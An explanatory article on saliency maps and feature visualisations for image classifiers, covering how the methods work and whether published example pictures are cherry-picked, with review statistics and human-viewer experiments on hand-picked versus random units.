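# Are saliency maps and feature visualisations representative? Cherry-picking and sanity checks

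## What saliency maps and feature visualisations are

Saliency maps and feature visualisations are pictures that researchers make to study neural networks that classify images. A saliency map scores each pixel or region of a particular photograph by how much it counted towards the network's output, and usually appears as a heatmap. "Attribution" means the same thing in this literature. To make a feature visualisation, a computer starts with a synthetic image rather than a photograph and changes it step by step until it strongly excites one chosen part of the network. The finished image should show what that part responds to.

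Researchers want such pictures for debugging and for people who have to act on a network's output. In *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) give the example of a network that predicts a medical condition from a scan, where a map could show the doctor which part of the scan was behind the prediction. But there is no ground truth for how important a pixel was, as Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) note in their review *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI*, so it is hard to tell a correct map from one that merely looks sensible.

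### A classifier and its gradient

Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) trained the network in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* on 1.2 million photographs from ImageNet, a collection in which each picture has one of 1,000 class labels. The network receives a photograph as a grid of numbers, three per pixel for red, green and blue. It processes them through a stack of layers, each computing new numbers from the previous layer's numbers.

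The first five layers are convolutional. A convolutional layer slides a set of small filters across the grid. At every position, it multiplies the numbers under each filter by that filter's weights, which are adjusted in training, and adds up the results. Each filter produces one channel, a grid with one response for each position. The first layer in this network has 64 channels and the next four have 256 each. A single number in such a grid is a neuron, and "unit" will mean either one neuron or one whole channel. A unit's activation is its value for a given image. According to *Learned Features*, a chapter of an online textbook, early layers usually pick up edges and simple textures, and later ones pick up more complex features.

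After adding up, the layer applies a ReLU (rectified linear unit), $\mathrm{ReLU}(z)=\max(z,0)$, which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. The network ends with fully connected layers, in which every number feeds into every number of the next layer. They output 1,000 scores, one per class, and $S_c(x)$ denotes the score of class $c$ on image $x$. A final step, the softmax, converts the scores into probabilities that sum to one, but most of the methods below use the scores.

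Suppose the photograph shows a boxer dog beside a cat, and $c$ is "boxer". If one pixel value increases by a tiny amount, the boxer score rises or falls slightly. The ratio of the score change to the pixel change is the derivative of the score with respect to that pixel value, and the gradient is the list of these derivatives for all the pixel values. Backpropagation computes the whole list in one pass from the score back to the image. When the backward signal reaches a ReLU, it passes through unchanged if the ReLU's input was positive and becomes zero if the input was negative.

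### Seven ways to draw a saliency map

The simplest map is the *gradient* itself:

$$E_{\text{grad}}(x)=\frac{\partial S_c(x)}{\partial x}$$

The saliency map marks the pixels where a small change would move the boxer score most. Simonyan and colleagues motivate it with a linear model, $S_c(x)=w\cdot x+b$, in which the size of each weight measures how much the corresponding pixel matters. A deep network is far from linear, but a linear function approximates it near any given photograph, and the gradient gives that function's weights. For a colour image, they take the largest absolute value among each pixel's three colour derivatives, so that each pixel gets one number.

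*Gradient times input* multiplies each pixel's derivative by the pixel's value (the symbol $\odot$ stands for multiplication pixel by pixel):

$$E(x)=x\odot\frac{\partial S_c(x)}{\partial x}$$

Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues (2016), in *Not Just a Black Box*, interpreted the product as a first-order estimate of how the output would change if the input went to zero, and they judged the resulting maps much better than plain gradients. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, found that the products do look simpler and sharper, but that some of the sharpness may come from the photograph, because an edge in the input can produce an edge in the map even where the gradient has none. Also, if black has the value zero, a black ball on a white background can never be highlighted in the map, however much the classifier depends on it.

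Neither map copes with saturation, which Sundararajan and colleagues illustrate with a network of one variable, $f(x)=1-\mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$. The output climbs from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and stays flat afterwards. At $x=2$ the gradient is zero, so both the gradient and gradient times input give $x$ no credit, although $x$ is the only thing that could have raised the output. Their remedy, *integrated gradients*, needs a baseline image $x'$, normally a black one, and adds up the gradient along the straight line from the baseline to the photograph:

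$$E_{\text{IG}}(x)=(x-x')\odot\int_0^1\frac{\partial S_c\big(x'+\alpha(x-x')\big)}{\partial x}\,d\alpha$$

The method gradually brightens the photograph from black and tracks how much each pixel changes the score. In the toy network, the gradient is 1 over the first half of the path and 0 over the second, so its average is one half. Multiplying this by the distance of 2 gives $x$ a credit of 1, which is exactly the rise in the output. In general, the scores in the map sum to the difference between the output on the photograph and the output on the baseline, a property called completeness. In practice, 20 to 300 gradient computations are enough to approximate the integral.

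For a linear model the gradient is $w$ everywhere on the path, so with a black baseline integrated gradients gives $x\odot w$, the same as gradient times input. The black ball is still invisible, since a pixel that equals its baseline value gets zero. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018), which tested all the methods described here, gives half of $x\odot w$ instead. The factor of one half violates completeness but doesn't change how the map ranks the pixels.

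Mathematics doesn't single out one correct map, because the result depends on which axioms one chooses. Sundararajan and colleagues argued that integrated gradients is the only method of its family that treats interchangeable variables alike. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) report in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* that other researchers have since found counterexamples to the original paper's uniqueness claims, and they prove uniqueness again from different sets of axioms. For the function $\min(x_1,x_2)$ with input $(1,3)$ and a baseline of zeros, integrated gradients gives all the credit to $x_1$, while the Shapley–Shubik method, which comes from the economics of cost sharing, gives each variable half. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring one answer seems "somewhat subjective", even for a function this simple.

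*SmoothGrad* addresses a different complaint, that gradient maps look speckled. Smilkov and colleagues found that the derivative for a single pixel can swing sharply while the photograph changes by less than the eye can see. They therefore add random noise to the photograph $n$ times and average the maps:

$$E_{\text{SG}}(x)=\frac1n\sum_{k=1}^{n}E(x+g_k),\qquad g_k\sim\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2)$$

Here $E$ may be the gradient or any other map, and $\sigma$ sets the strength of the noise. They recommend noise of 10 to 20 per cent of the range of pixel values, and saw little further change beyond 50 samples. They chose both numbers by eye, since they knew of no accepted way to score the maps. They leave open whether the speckle is an artefact or accurately shows that the network depends on scattered pixels.

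*Guided backpropagation* alters the backward pass itself. Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014) introduced it in *Striving for Simplicity*. Let $z$ be the number that entered a ReLU on the way forward and $R$ the signal that arrives at it on the way back. Ordinary backpropagation passes on $R$ whenever $z>0$. Guided backpropagation also requires the signal to be positive:

$$R_{\text{passed on}}=\mathbf 1[z>0]\;\mathbf 1[R>0]\;R$$

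If $z=2$ and $R=-3$, ordinary backpropagation passes back $-3$ and guided backpropagation passes back $0$. Guided backpropagation is meant to drop the signals from neurons that lower the activation under study and keep those from neurons that raise it. The resulting pictures are very clean, but they are no longer gradients of anything in the network. Springenberg and colleagues acknowledge this, writing that the rule computes an "imputed version" of the gradient.

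*Grad-CAM* avoids the pixels altogether and works at the last convolutional layer, where channels respond to things like parts of objects but still keep track of position. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, first weight each channel by its average gradient. With $A^k_{ij}$ for the activation of channel $k$ at position $(i,j)$, and $Z$ for the number of positions,

$$\alpha_k^c=\frac1Z\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial A^k_{ij}},\qquad E_{\text{Grad-CAM}}=\mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k\alpha_k^cA^k\Big)$$

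The map is thus a weighted sum of the channels, with the negative values cut off because those regions probably belong to other classes. It is coarse, a grid of 14 by 14 cells in the networks of the time. It does separate the dog from the cat, whereas the guided backpropagation maps for "boxer" and "tiger cat" on the same photograph came out nearly identical. *Guided Grad-CAM* is an attempt to have both virtues. It enlarges the Grad-CAM map to the size of the photograph and multiplies it by the guided backpropagation map:

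$$E_{\text{Guided Grad-CAM}}=\mathrm{upsample}(E_{\text{Grad-CAM}})\odot E_{\text{GBP}}$$

All the fine detail, such as the cat's stripes, has to come from guided backpropagation, because a 14 by 14 grid is too coarse to show it.

The same gradients can produce different pictures depending on how they are displayed. Gradients are positive at some pixels and negative at others, and a map can show the signs or only the absolute values. Smilkov and colleagues found that absolute values gave clearer pictures on ImageNet. They suggest this is because a dark ball on a bright background gives a negative gradient and a white ball on a dark background gives a positive one, so the sign may depend more on the lighting than on the ball. They also cap the most extreme values at about the 99th percentile, because a few very large gradients can otherwise leave the rest of the map almost black.

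### Feature visualisations and what makes them legible

Activation maximisation, the technique behind feature visualisations, uses the same gradient for another purpose. Training keeps the photographs fixed and adjusts the weights. Activation maximisation keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the image. With $a(x)$ for the activation of the chosen unit, the aim is

$$x^*=\arg\max_x\;\big[a(x)-\lambda\,\mathcal R(x)\big]$$

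where $\mathcal R$ is a regulariser, a penalty on images of an unwanted kind, and $\lambda$ sets its strength. The computer takes repeated small steps uphill, replacing $x$ by $x$ plus a small multiple of the gradient of the bracket. Simonyan and colleagues did this for whole classes, with $a(x)=S_c(x)$ and the sum of squared pixel values as the penalty, starting from a blank image. They maximised the score and not the probability, because a class's probability can also rise when the scores of the other classes fall.

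Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017), in *Feature Visualization*, applied the technique to the inner channels of GoogLeNet, an ImageNet classifier from Google, starting from random noise. They report that the technique does not really work without further precautions, because the image fills with nonsensical, high-frequency patterns (alternating over a pixel or two) that would not appear in a photograph but make the channel respond strongly. They do not claim to understand this fully. Part of the cause seems to be that many layers skip positions or pool neighbouring ones, which creates a checkerboard pattern in the gradient during the backward pass. They also see a close relation between these patterns and adversarial examples, images with tiny alterations that make a network misclassify them.

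The methods that make the published pictures legible all work by keeping these patterns out. One method is to penalise differences between neighbouring pixels, or blur the image a little at every step, though this suppresses real edges along with the noise. Another is to shift, rotate and rescale the image at random before each step, which favours patterns that don't depend on every pixel being in exactly the right place. A third is to use a learned prior, such as a second network trained to generate realistic photographs, and search only among the images it can produce.

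Olah and colleagues made most of the pictures in their article by optimising an image for 2,560 steps. Each step pads the image, shifts it by up to 16 pixels, rescales it by up to 5 per cent, rotates it by up to 5 degrees and shifts it again by up to 8 pixels. The steps change the image's component waves and colour combinations rather than its pixels directly. The waves are scaled so that coarse and fine ones carry equal energy, and the colour combinations are derived from the colour correlations of the training photographs. This change of coordinates greatly affects the result, but Olah and colleagues are not sure whether it only speeds up the search or steers it towards different images.

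Part of a feature visualisation's appearance comes from the method, and how much depends on the regulariser. Learned priors give the most photorealistic results, but Olah and colleagues warn that it may be unclear what came from the network under study and what came from the prior. If fur appears in the picture, the unit may respond to fur, or the prior may have supplied it.

Even a faithful picture may show only part of what its unit responds to. For one GoogLeNet channel (layer mixed4a, unit 143), the plain procedure produced something like the top of a dog's head, with eyes. When Olah and colleagues generated several images at once and rewarded differences between them, some had no eyes, and fur texture looked like the better description. Natural examples, meaning real images that strongly activate the unit, included a spoon and supported this description.

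### Measuring how alike two maps are

Most tests of saliency methods compare two maps of the same photograph, such as one from a trained network and one from a network with random weights. Two measures are commonly used for this comparison.

Rank correlation, or Spearman's correlation, ignores the sizes of the scores and compares only their order. List the $n$ pixels of each map from lowest to highest, and let $d_i$ be the difference between pixel $i$'s two ranks. When there are no ties,

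$$\rho=1-\frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

The result is 1 for the same order, $-1$ for the reverse order and close to 0 for unrelated orders. It depends heavily on whether one takes absolute values first. Here are two maps of four pixels that differ only in the signs of the middle two.

| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Pixel 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Map A | 0.8 | −0.6 | 0.4 | −0.2 |
| Map B | 0.8 | 0.6 | −0.4 | −0.2 |
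| Rank in A (1 = lowest) | 4 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Rank in B (1 = lowest) | 4 | 3 | 1 | 2 |

With absolute values, the maps are identical and $\rho=1$. With signs, the squared rank differences sum to 8, and $\rho=1-48/60=0.2$. If a coin toss decides each sign in map B, the absolute-value correlation stays at 1. The signed correlation averages exactly 0 over the sixteen possible patterns, because each pattern has an opposite whose correlation cancels it. Whether scrambling only the signs appears to change a map therefore depends on whether the measure uses absolute values.

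The structural similarity index (SSIM) aims closer to what a viewer sees. It slides a small window over both maps and compares the means $\mu$, the variances $\sigma^2$ and the covariance $\sigma_{AB}$ inside it, which stand for local brightness, contrast and structure:

$$\mathrm{SSIM}(A,B)=\frac{(2\mu_A\mu_B+C_1)(2\sigma_{AB}+C_2)}{(\mu_A^2+\mu_B^2+C_1)(\sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2+C_2)}$$

The final score is the average over all windows, and identical maps score 1. The small constants $C_1$ and $C_2$ prevent division by zero. But where both maps are almost flat and close to zero, the constants dominate, and the window scores near 1 whatever faint pattern it contains. If we treat the four pixels above as a single window and leave out the constants, the signed maps score about 0.06.

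Adebayo and colleagues used both measures, computing SSIM on signed maps with 5-pixel windows. To find out what scores unrelated images get, they compared real saliency maps of 50 ImageNet photographs with random noise. The average rank correlations and SSIM scores were all within 0.001 of zero.

### Two doubts that come apart

Readers may distrust an attractive saliency map or feature visualisation in a paper for two reasons. The example may be unrepresentative because someone chose it for looking better than many others, or the method may produce plausible images regardless of what the network has learned. People call both problems "cherry-picking", but either can occur without the other.

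An author might compute gradient maps for 200 photographs, find that 30 of them fall neatly on the object, and print six of those 30. The printed maps would not be typical of the 200, even though the method depends directly on the network. For a linear model, the gradient map is the list of learned weights, so different weights give a different map. The same author could pick six attractive channels out of hundreds for a page of feature visualisations, and each picture might still represent its own channel accurately.

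Conversely, images can be free of cherry-picking and still contain no information about any classifier. This would be true of an edge detector's output for every photograph in ImageNet, because an edge detector is a classical program that highlights sharp transitions in an image and involves no network or training. Adebayo and colleagues compared an edge detector's output with several saliency maps and found the resemblance striking. Activation maximisation with a strong learned prior runs a similar risk, since a generator of realistic photographs would return something photo-like even for a unit with random weights.

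Choosing photographs or units at random addresses cherry-picking, and Simonyan and colleagues printed maps for randomly selected test images. But random selection doesn't show that the maps depend on what the network learned. Testing that requires changing the network and checking whether the maps change too. When Adebayo and colleagues did this, some widely used maps hardly changed.

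## How the published pictures are chosen

*Feature Visualization*, the 2017 article by Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, opens with the most familiar gallery of feature visualisations, which is meant to show how GoogLeNet builds up its representation of images layer by layer. Google's announcement of the article used five grids of such images, with labels that begin with edges, textures and patterns. Someone who knows only these pictures could easily think that any channel of GoogLeNet would look as clear. Whether the pictures support that conclusion depends on how the channels were chosen.

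### What the 2017 article disclosed

The caption below the opening gallery doesn't explain how the channels were chosen, but it links to an appendix with pictures of every channel. A later figure shows random directions, which are weighted mixtures of many units, together with the images that excite each mixture. Its caption describes the examples as "hand-picked for interpretability". Olah and colleagues write that random directions often seem interpretable, though less often than single units. They give no number for either rate, and readers can't estimate one from hand-picked examples.

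Schubert's *Feature Visualization — Appendix* covers every unit in nine layers of the network, from 3a to 5b, and openly notes where the pictures become unclear. Six of the layers have four labelled channels each, including billiard balls in 4b, palm trees and dogs on leashes in 4c, and traffic lights in 5a. The appendix recommends 4c as the best layer to explore first. In 4d, some units begin to react to several unrelated things. In 4e, one unit responds to both satellite dishes and sombreros, and another to turtle shells and fretted instruments. The pictures in 5a are harder to interpret, and the appendix describes those in 5b, which has no labelled channels, as "mostly nonsensical collages".

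The 24 labelled channels are also a selection, but readers of the appendix can look at each one's neighbours. In 2020 Olah, Schubert and four other researchers sorted all 1,056 units in the network's first five layers into families. They cautioned that many families were categories of convenience. They also said they used a feature visualisation much as a programmer uses a variable name, as a memorable label for a unit and not a full account of what it does.

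In April 2020 OpenAI extended the idea to other networks with *Microscope*, a collection of pictures of every neuron in the significant layers of several widely studied image networks (eight in one part of the announcement, nine in another). Schubert was one of the main contributors, and Olah also contributed. Besides feature visualisations, the collection includes natural examples and plots of how units respond to families of synthetic images (InfoQ, 2020).

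Each neuron in Microscope has its own link. In OpenAI's example of why this is useful, a researcher claims that unit 447 in layer 4c of GoogLeNet detects cars, and that it is built from a wheel detector and a window detector in layer 4b. Anyone can then open all three units and check. Producing the pictures for a whole network can take hundreds of GPU hours, so few readers would have made them themselves.

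Tools that let the viewer choose the unit predate *Microscope*. The software from *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization* (2015) shows nine synthetic images for whichever channel the user selects, next to the nine image patches from the training set that excite it most. *Peeking inside Convnets* (2016), an online gallery, includes some pictures that are hard to interpret, but the natural examples for those units showed that they respond to grids, out-of-focus backgrounds and close-up shots with a shallow focus. So a unit with an illegible picture may still respond to something specific that the picture failed to convey.

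### Casper's comparison

In 2023 Stephen Casper, an interpretability researcher, compared the 2017 gallery with pictures from Microscope. He suggested that readers look up some arbitrary units there, and reproduced a few from a deep layer of Inception-v4, a later relative of GoogLeNet. These pictures were much less clear than the ones at the top of the 2017 article. Casper, who often works with feature visualisations, said they were typical.

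This comparison has obvious weaknesses as a measure of cherry-picking. The two sets of pictures come from different networks, and one set spans many layers while the other comes from a single deep layer. The deepest layer of GoogLeNet gives mostly nonsense, according to the appendix. Casper also didn't describe how he drew his units, so readers have to rely on his experience or look for themselves. Isolating the effect of selection would require random channels from the same layers of the same network, visualised with the same settings. Still, his main observation that the 2017 gallery is clearer than a typical page of units from the deep layers is hard to dispute, since the appendix also supports it.

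Casper accepts that attractive examples help a reader to get an intuition quickly, and admits that he has put his own best pictures in the first figure of a paper. He objects to papers that rest their argument on one selected example after another, with no systematic test and no correction for the number of things the researchers looked at. The correction matters because a large network offers many chances for coincidence. If a researcher looks at 512 units, and each has a 1 per cent chance of suggesting a convincing but false story, the researcher should expect about five false stories.

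One of Casper's examples is a GoogLeNet unit (layer mixed4e, unit 55) for which Olah and colleagues obtained pictures of cats, foxes and cars. Casper thought the cars looked more like pool tables. He considered it a great hypothesis that the unit responds to several unrelated things, but he didn't think the pictures could establish this as a complete account. Olah and colleagues themselves concluded from the unit only that single neurons may not be the right pieces for understanding a network.

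Casper's more ambitious criticism concerns the whole field. If researchers judge methods by the pictures in papers, and every paper prints its best ones, the methods with the most impressive best cases will attract the attention and further work. A method that gives spectacular pictures for 5 per cent of the units in a network and rubbish for the rest would look better in a six-picture figure than one that gives plain but usable pictures for 60 per cent. But someone who needs to find a fault in a network can't choose where it will be, and would be better off with the second method. Casper wants interpretability tools for finding such faults, so he argues that their average and worst cases should count for more than their best.

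Casper argues from incentives and offers no measurements of methods whose best and average cases have diverged. Improvements to the best pictures may usually improve the ordinary ones too. The 2017 techniques for removing high-frequency noise, for instance, apply to every unit. But the argument does show that we couldn't tell whether the ordinary pictures had improved by comparing only the best ones.

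Casper also asked why researchers need optimised images if they then check them against natural examples. A commenter replied that the 2017 article had an answer. *Feature Visualization* says that optimised images help separate what causes a unit to respond from what merely accompanies the cause. Several units may respond strongly to similar photographs, while their optimised images suggest that each responds to a different aspect of them. If a unit's natural examples all show dogs on grass, say, the photographs don't reveal whether it responds to the fur, the ears or the grass. If only the fur excites the unit, an optimised image need not include the grass.

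Casper agreed that feature visualisations can add something to natural examples, and said he had never heard anyone claim that they were simply better. He still wanted a test on a task that would show how much they add. It seems right for the disagreement to end there, because a few well-chosen units can show that optimised images sometimes help, but not how often.

### Seven places where selection can enter

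So far the selection has been of units. An author makes other choices too, and each can favour an attractive picture.

| Choice | How it can favour attractive pictures |
|---|---|
| Unit | Show the few channels of a layer whose pictures are recognisable |
| Input image | Show saliency maps for photographs where the map falls neatly on the object |
| Random seed | Restart the optimisation from new noise and keep the best result |
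| Regulariser | Adjust the penalties and random shifts until the pictures look natural |
| Colour scale | Take absolute values, or cap the extremes, until the heatmap stands out |
| Method | Run several saliency methods and print the one with the most sensible map |
| Decision to publish | Write up the project if the pictures are good and drop it if they are not |

Trying several random seeds and regularisers quickly raises the chance of getting a good picture. If a single run of activation maximisation has a 10 per cent chance of giving a good picture for some unit, an author who tries ten seeds has a $1-0.9^{10}$, or 65 per cent, chance of getting at least one. With three regularisers and ten seeds for each, the chance rises to $1-0.9^{30}$, or about 96 per cent. These figures assume that the runs are independent, but runs for the same unit tend to resemble one another, so the real gain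 would be smaller. Readers of the finished paper cannot see how many runs there were.

The regulariser is a special case because it affects all the pictures at once. Explainable Intelligent Systems, a research project on explainability, objects that researchers have repeatedly adjusted feature visualisation methods to make the results intelligible to people, chiefly by removing high-frequency patterns. Publishing a picture of every unit doesn't solve this problem. Microscope's pictures all come from the software library that grew out of the 2017 work, so even a random sample of them contains only pictures that have already been made more legible.

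Olah and colleagues openly tweak their settings because no setting is neutral. *Feature Visualization* describes a spectrum from weak to strong regularisation, with drawbacks at either end, so an author has to choose. An author can, however, fix the settings before looking at the units, use them for all the units, and publish them. The 2017 article does give its settings in full.

The decision to publish is the hardest one to check, because nobody outside a laboratory can look up the methods that produced ugly pictures and never became a paper. The choice of units and seeds is easier to check. A reader can look up the neighbours of a pictured unit and, if the code is available, rerun the method with new seeds.

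### Unverified examples and unnoticed choices

In their position paper *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, Leavitt and Morcos (2020) argue that visual inspection can lead to cherry-picking "intentionally or unintentionally". They say researchers too seldom check their assumptions that a method faithfully represents the network and that the examples shown faithfully represent the phenomenon they are meant to illustrate.

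Leavitt and Morcos borrow the term "researcher degrees of freedom" from the psychologist Joseph Simmons and his colleagues, who use it for the many small decisions in a study, such as whether to collect more data, which observations to exclude and which measures to combine. Each decision may be defensible, but decisions made after seeing the results tend to favour the result the researcher hoped for. Leavitt and Morcos think the danger is greater with pictures, because a striking image gives a strong feeling of understanding whether or not it is accurate. They compare visual inspection to a Rorschach test, in which people project their own ideas onto an inkblot.

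Feature visualisations can also mislead when nobody has cherry-picked them, because activation maximisation itself selects the single image that activates a unit most strongly. Leavitt and Morcos give an example from the machine learning researcher Ferenc Huszár, in which a unit responds to images of pure static. Each pixel value in these images varies randomly around mid-grey, following a bell curve. Mid-grey is the most probable value for each pixel, so the most probable image is a plain grey square. If the unit's activation rises with an image's probability, activation maximisation will return the grey square, which looks nothing like static.

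The gap is very large in an image of ordinary size. An image of 224 by 224 pixels with three colours has 150,528 values. If each varies around grey with a standard deviation of 1, practically every sample of static is about $\sqrt{150{,}528}\approx 388$ from the grey square. The optimum is at distance zero, where there are no samples. Natural examples guard against this error, though the usual "top nine" are also extremes. Olah and colleagues point out that a dataset also contains images that excite a unit moderately or weakly, which optimisation doesn't normally provide.

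The clearest units may also not be the ones that matter most. Leavitt and Morcos discuss experiments on class selectivity, or how much a unit's response differs between classes of images. Morcos and colleagues found that networks with more selective units did no better on new images and sometimes did worse. Another team disabled many units together and found that selectivity helped slightly. Leavitt and Morcos then trained networks with a penalty on selectivity and found that the networks could largely do without it. This evidence bears only indirectly on galleries, because a unit can have a legible picture without being selective for any class (a fur detector responds to many kinds of animal). But it counts against assuming that an easily described unit is important.

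Leavitt and Morcos recommend that researchers compare their examples with a meaningful baseline, or show where each example lies in the distribution it came from. In a gallery, each caption could state, for instance, that viewers found the picture clearer than 95 per cent of those from its layer. They also want researchers to test hypotheses stronger than the claim that something exists. One well-tested unit is enough to support an existence claim, such as that GoogLeNet contains a unit that responds to billiard balls, even if someone went looking for that unit. But its picture provides almost no evidence that feature visualisation reveals what GoogLeNet's units do in general.

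### How often papers go beyond examples

Two reviews have counted how researchers evaluate explanation methods. Nauta, Trienes and colleagues (2022), in *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods*, searched twelve major computer science conferences from 2014 to 2020 for papers whose titles contained words such as "explain" or "interpretable". Of the 606 papers they found, 312 introduced an explanation method of some kind. In 33 per cent of these, the only evaluation was anecdotal, which means that the authors showed individual examples and judged them convincing. Another 58 per cent included a quantitative evaluation. A user study appeared in 22 per cent, and fewer than a quarter of those studies involved experts in the relevant field. (The last two groups overlap.)

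The share of purely anecdotal papers fell over the period. Earlier surveys had found even less testing. One survey, covering 190 studies from 1990 to 2017, found that only 21 per cent had any evaluation beyond toy examples. But a quantitative evaluation does not always test the method. Nauta and colleagues distinguish twelve qualities of an explanation, and 73 papers measured exactly one of them. Often this was coherence, or how well the explanation agrees with what people already believe. A saliency map that highlights the dog in a picture scores well on coherence whether or not the network used the dog.

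The review's sample includes explanations of text, tables and graphs as well as the pictures discussed here, and its title search misses papers called "Feature Visualization" or "Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks". The reviewers didn't read appendices, where some authors may have put their tests.

Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) report a much lower figure in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*. They found 18,254 papers on explainable AI in Scopus, a large database of research literature, and filtered them for phrases that suggest tests with people. That left 253 papers, of which 16 were off topic. Three reviewers scored each of the rest and found that 128 included tests of their method with people, or 0.7 per cent of the original 18,254.

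The figure is probably too low, since the filter examined only titles and abstracts. It looked for words like "human" or "user" directly before words like "experiment", "evaluation" or "feedback", but "study" was not on the list. A paper whose only such phrase is "a user study" would therefore count as untested. Suh and colleagues argue that even a tenfold error would raise the share to only 7 per cent, but the share in the earlier review was 22 per cent, about thirty times their figure. The two results don't strictly contradict each other, because the earlier review covered new methods at leading conferences, while Suh and colleagues covered nearly everything that mentions explainable AI. Still, the gap suggests that a tenfold allowance for error may be too small.

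Even among the 128 papers, the tests were often limited. Thirteen papers didn't report how many people took part, some relied on two or three experts, and in many, participants did little more than say whether they found the explanation explainable.

Casper looked at all four papers from NeurIPS 2021, a leading machine learning conference, that had "interpretability" in the title. He used this rule to avoid picking out bad examples, and judged that none of the papers had tested its method in a way that would convince an engineer. Four papers are too few to settle much, since a 95 per cent confidence interval for the share of convincing papers reaches up to 60 per cent.

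The counts in these reviews show how often a reader has only examples to go on, but they don't measure cherry-picking. A paper with purely anecdotal evidence may have picked its pictures at random, and a paper full of measurements may still print its six best. Finding out how far the published examples differ from the rest requires a sample of the rest.

### What a random sample would add

Suppose a layer has 512 channels and 10 per cent of them have readable pictures. That gives about 51 readable pictures, enough to fill several galleries. If we draw six channels at random, however, the chance that all six have readable pictures is about one in a million ($0.1^6$), and the chance that none do is about 53 per cent ($0.9^6$).

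Six readable pictures therefore support very different conclusions depending on how the author chose them, though the printed page would look the same. If the author drew the six at random and all were readable, a 95 per cent interval for the readable share of the layer would start at about 54 per cent, so most of the layer is probably readable. If the author searched the layer for them, they show only that at least six of its channels, just over 1 per cent, are readable.

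A modest sample is enough to get a useful estimate. Suppose that someone draws 60 of the 512 channels at random and finds 6 readable. With $\hat p=6/60=0.1$, $n=60$ and $z=1.96$, a standard formula for a 95 per cent interval, the Wilson interval, gives

$$\frac{\hat p+\frac{z^2}{2n}\pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\frac{z^2}{n}}\approx 0.124\pm0.077$$

The readable share is therefore between about 5 and 20 per cent, or 24 to 103 channels. This range is wide, but it rules out both a mostly readable layer and one with only a handful of readable channels. Drawing such a sample would take an afternoon, since Microscope and the 2017 appendix already contain the pictures.

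Whether a picture is "readable" depends partly on who is looking. A researcher who has spent years with these pictures may see a dog's snout where a newcomer sees a smear, and someone who expects the method to work may count borderline pictures as readable. *Peeking inside Convnets* describes units that looked meaningless until someone consulted the natural examples. The experiments that compare hand-picked with random units therefore give human viewers a task with right and wrong answers.

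## Do hand-picked units differ from random ones? Tests with human viewers

If a feature visualisation shows what a channel responds to, someone who has studied it should be able to predict which photographs will strongly activate that channel. Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) tested this on GoogLeNet in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, using visualisations made with the settings from the 2017 article.

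### Choosing between two photographs

Each trial is about one channel, whose activation is its average response over all positions in the image. On the right of the screen are nine reference images that excite the channel strongly, and on the left are nine that push its activation as low as possible. Between them are two new photographs, the query images. Out of 50,000 photographs, one is among the 110 that excite the channel most, and the other is among the 20 that excite it least. The viewer has to pick the one that excites the channel more, so a random guess is right half the time. They answer by clicking a number from 1 to 3, which also records their confidence. There is no time limit, and after each answer the screen shows which photograph was correct.

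The query images are always photographs. The reference images may be feature visualisations or natural examples, or there may be none. For the feature visualisations on the left side, the computer changes the image to lower the activation instead of raising it.

Ten people familiar with convolutional networks took part in Experiment I, which covered 45 channels. They chose correctly in 82 per cent of trials with synthetic references and 92 per cent with natural ones. Without references, their accuracy was close to chance. When they answered correctly, they were about 3.7 seconds faster with natural references than with synthetic ones.

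Feature visualisations clearly helped, but ordinary photographs helped more. The query images were also photographs, which may have given the photographs an advantage. Borowski and colleagues defend this choice because people mostly want to explain how networks behave on real images. They also found that the synthetic images excited the channels about ten times as strongly as the photographs did. When they stopped the optimisation early to match the photographs' activation, the synthetic images hardly resembled anything meaningful. A legible visualisation therefore shows a channel at a much higher activation than the photographs produced.

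Experiment II had 23 participants, 13 of them laypeople. It used 80 randomly chosen channels, 20 of them also used in Experiment I, and compared four layouts for the reference images. Experts and laypeople did about equally well. With nine references on each side, viewers scored 72 per cent with synthetic images and 91 per cent with natural ones. With a single strongly activating image and nothing on the left, the scores fell to 64 and 73 per cent. The single-image layout is the closest to what gallery readers see, since galleries usually print one picture per channel.

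### Nine hand-picked channels

Experiment I also compared hand-picked channels with random ones. Each of the nine GoogLeNet layers in the test has four parallel branches, three with filters of different sizes and one that first pools neighbouring positions. Borowski and colleagues drew one random channel from every branch of every layer, 36 in all. They added one hand-picked channel per layer, always from the pooling branch. Seven of these came from the appendix to the 2017 article, and the researchers themselves chose the other two, which were in the deepest layers.

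Viewers did slightly better on the hand-picked channels, but the difference was not statistically significant for synthetic references (p = .18) or natural ones (p = .59) taken separately. It was significant when the two were pooled (p = .035). Borowski and colleagues conclude that any effect is small and that hand-picked visualisations are a minor concern.

I don't think nine channels can support that much reassurance.

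Some channels are much easier than others whoever chose them, so a small set can come out ahead or behind by luck. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, later used the same task on nine networks, and in their pilot the share of correct answers had a standard deviation of 0.15. If the channels in Experiment I varied as much, the 95 per cent margin of error on the gap between 9 hand-picked and 36 random channels would be

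$$1.96\times0.15\times\sqrt{\tfrac19+\tfrac1{36}}\approx0.11$$

or 11 percentage points either way. The experiment could easily have missed a real advantage of five or ten points. The significance tests also treat the ten viewers as the sample, not the channels. Even the significant result is therefore evidence about how other viewers would do on these nine channels, and not about how anyone would do on other hand-picked channels.

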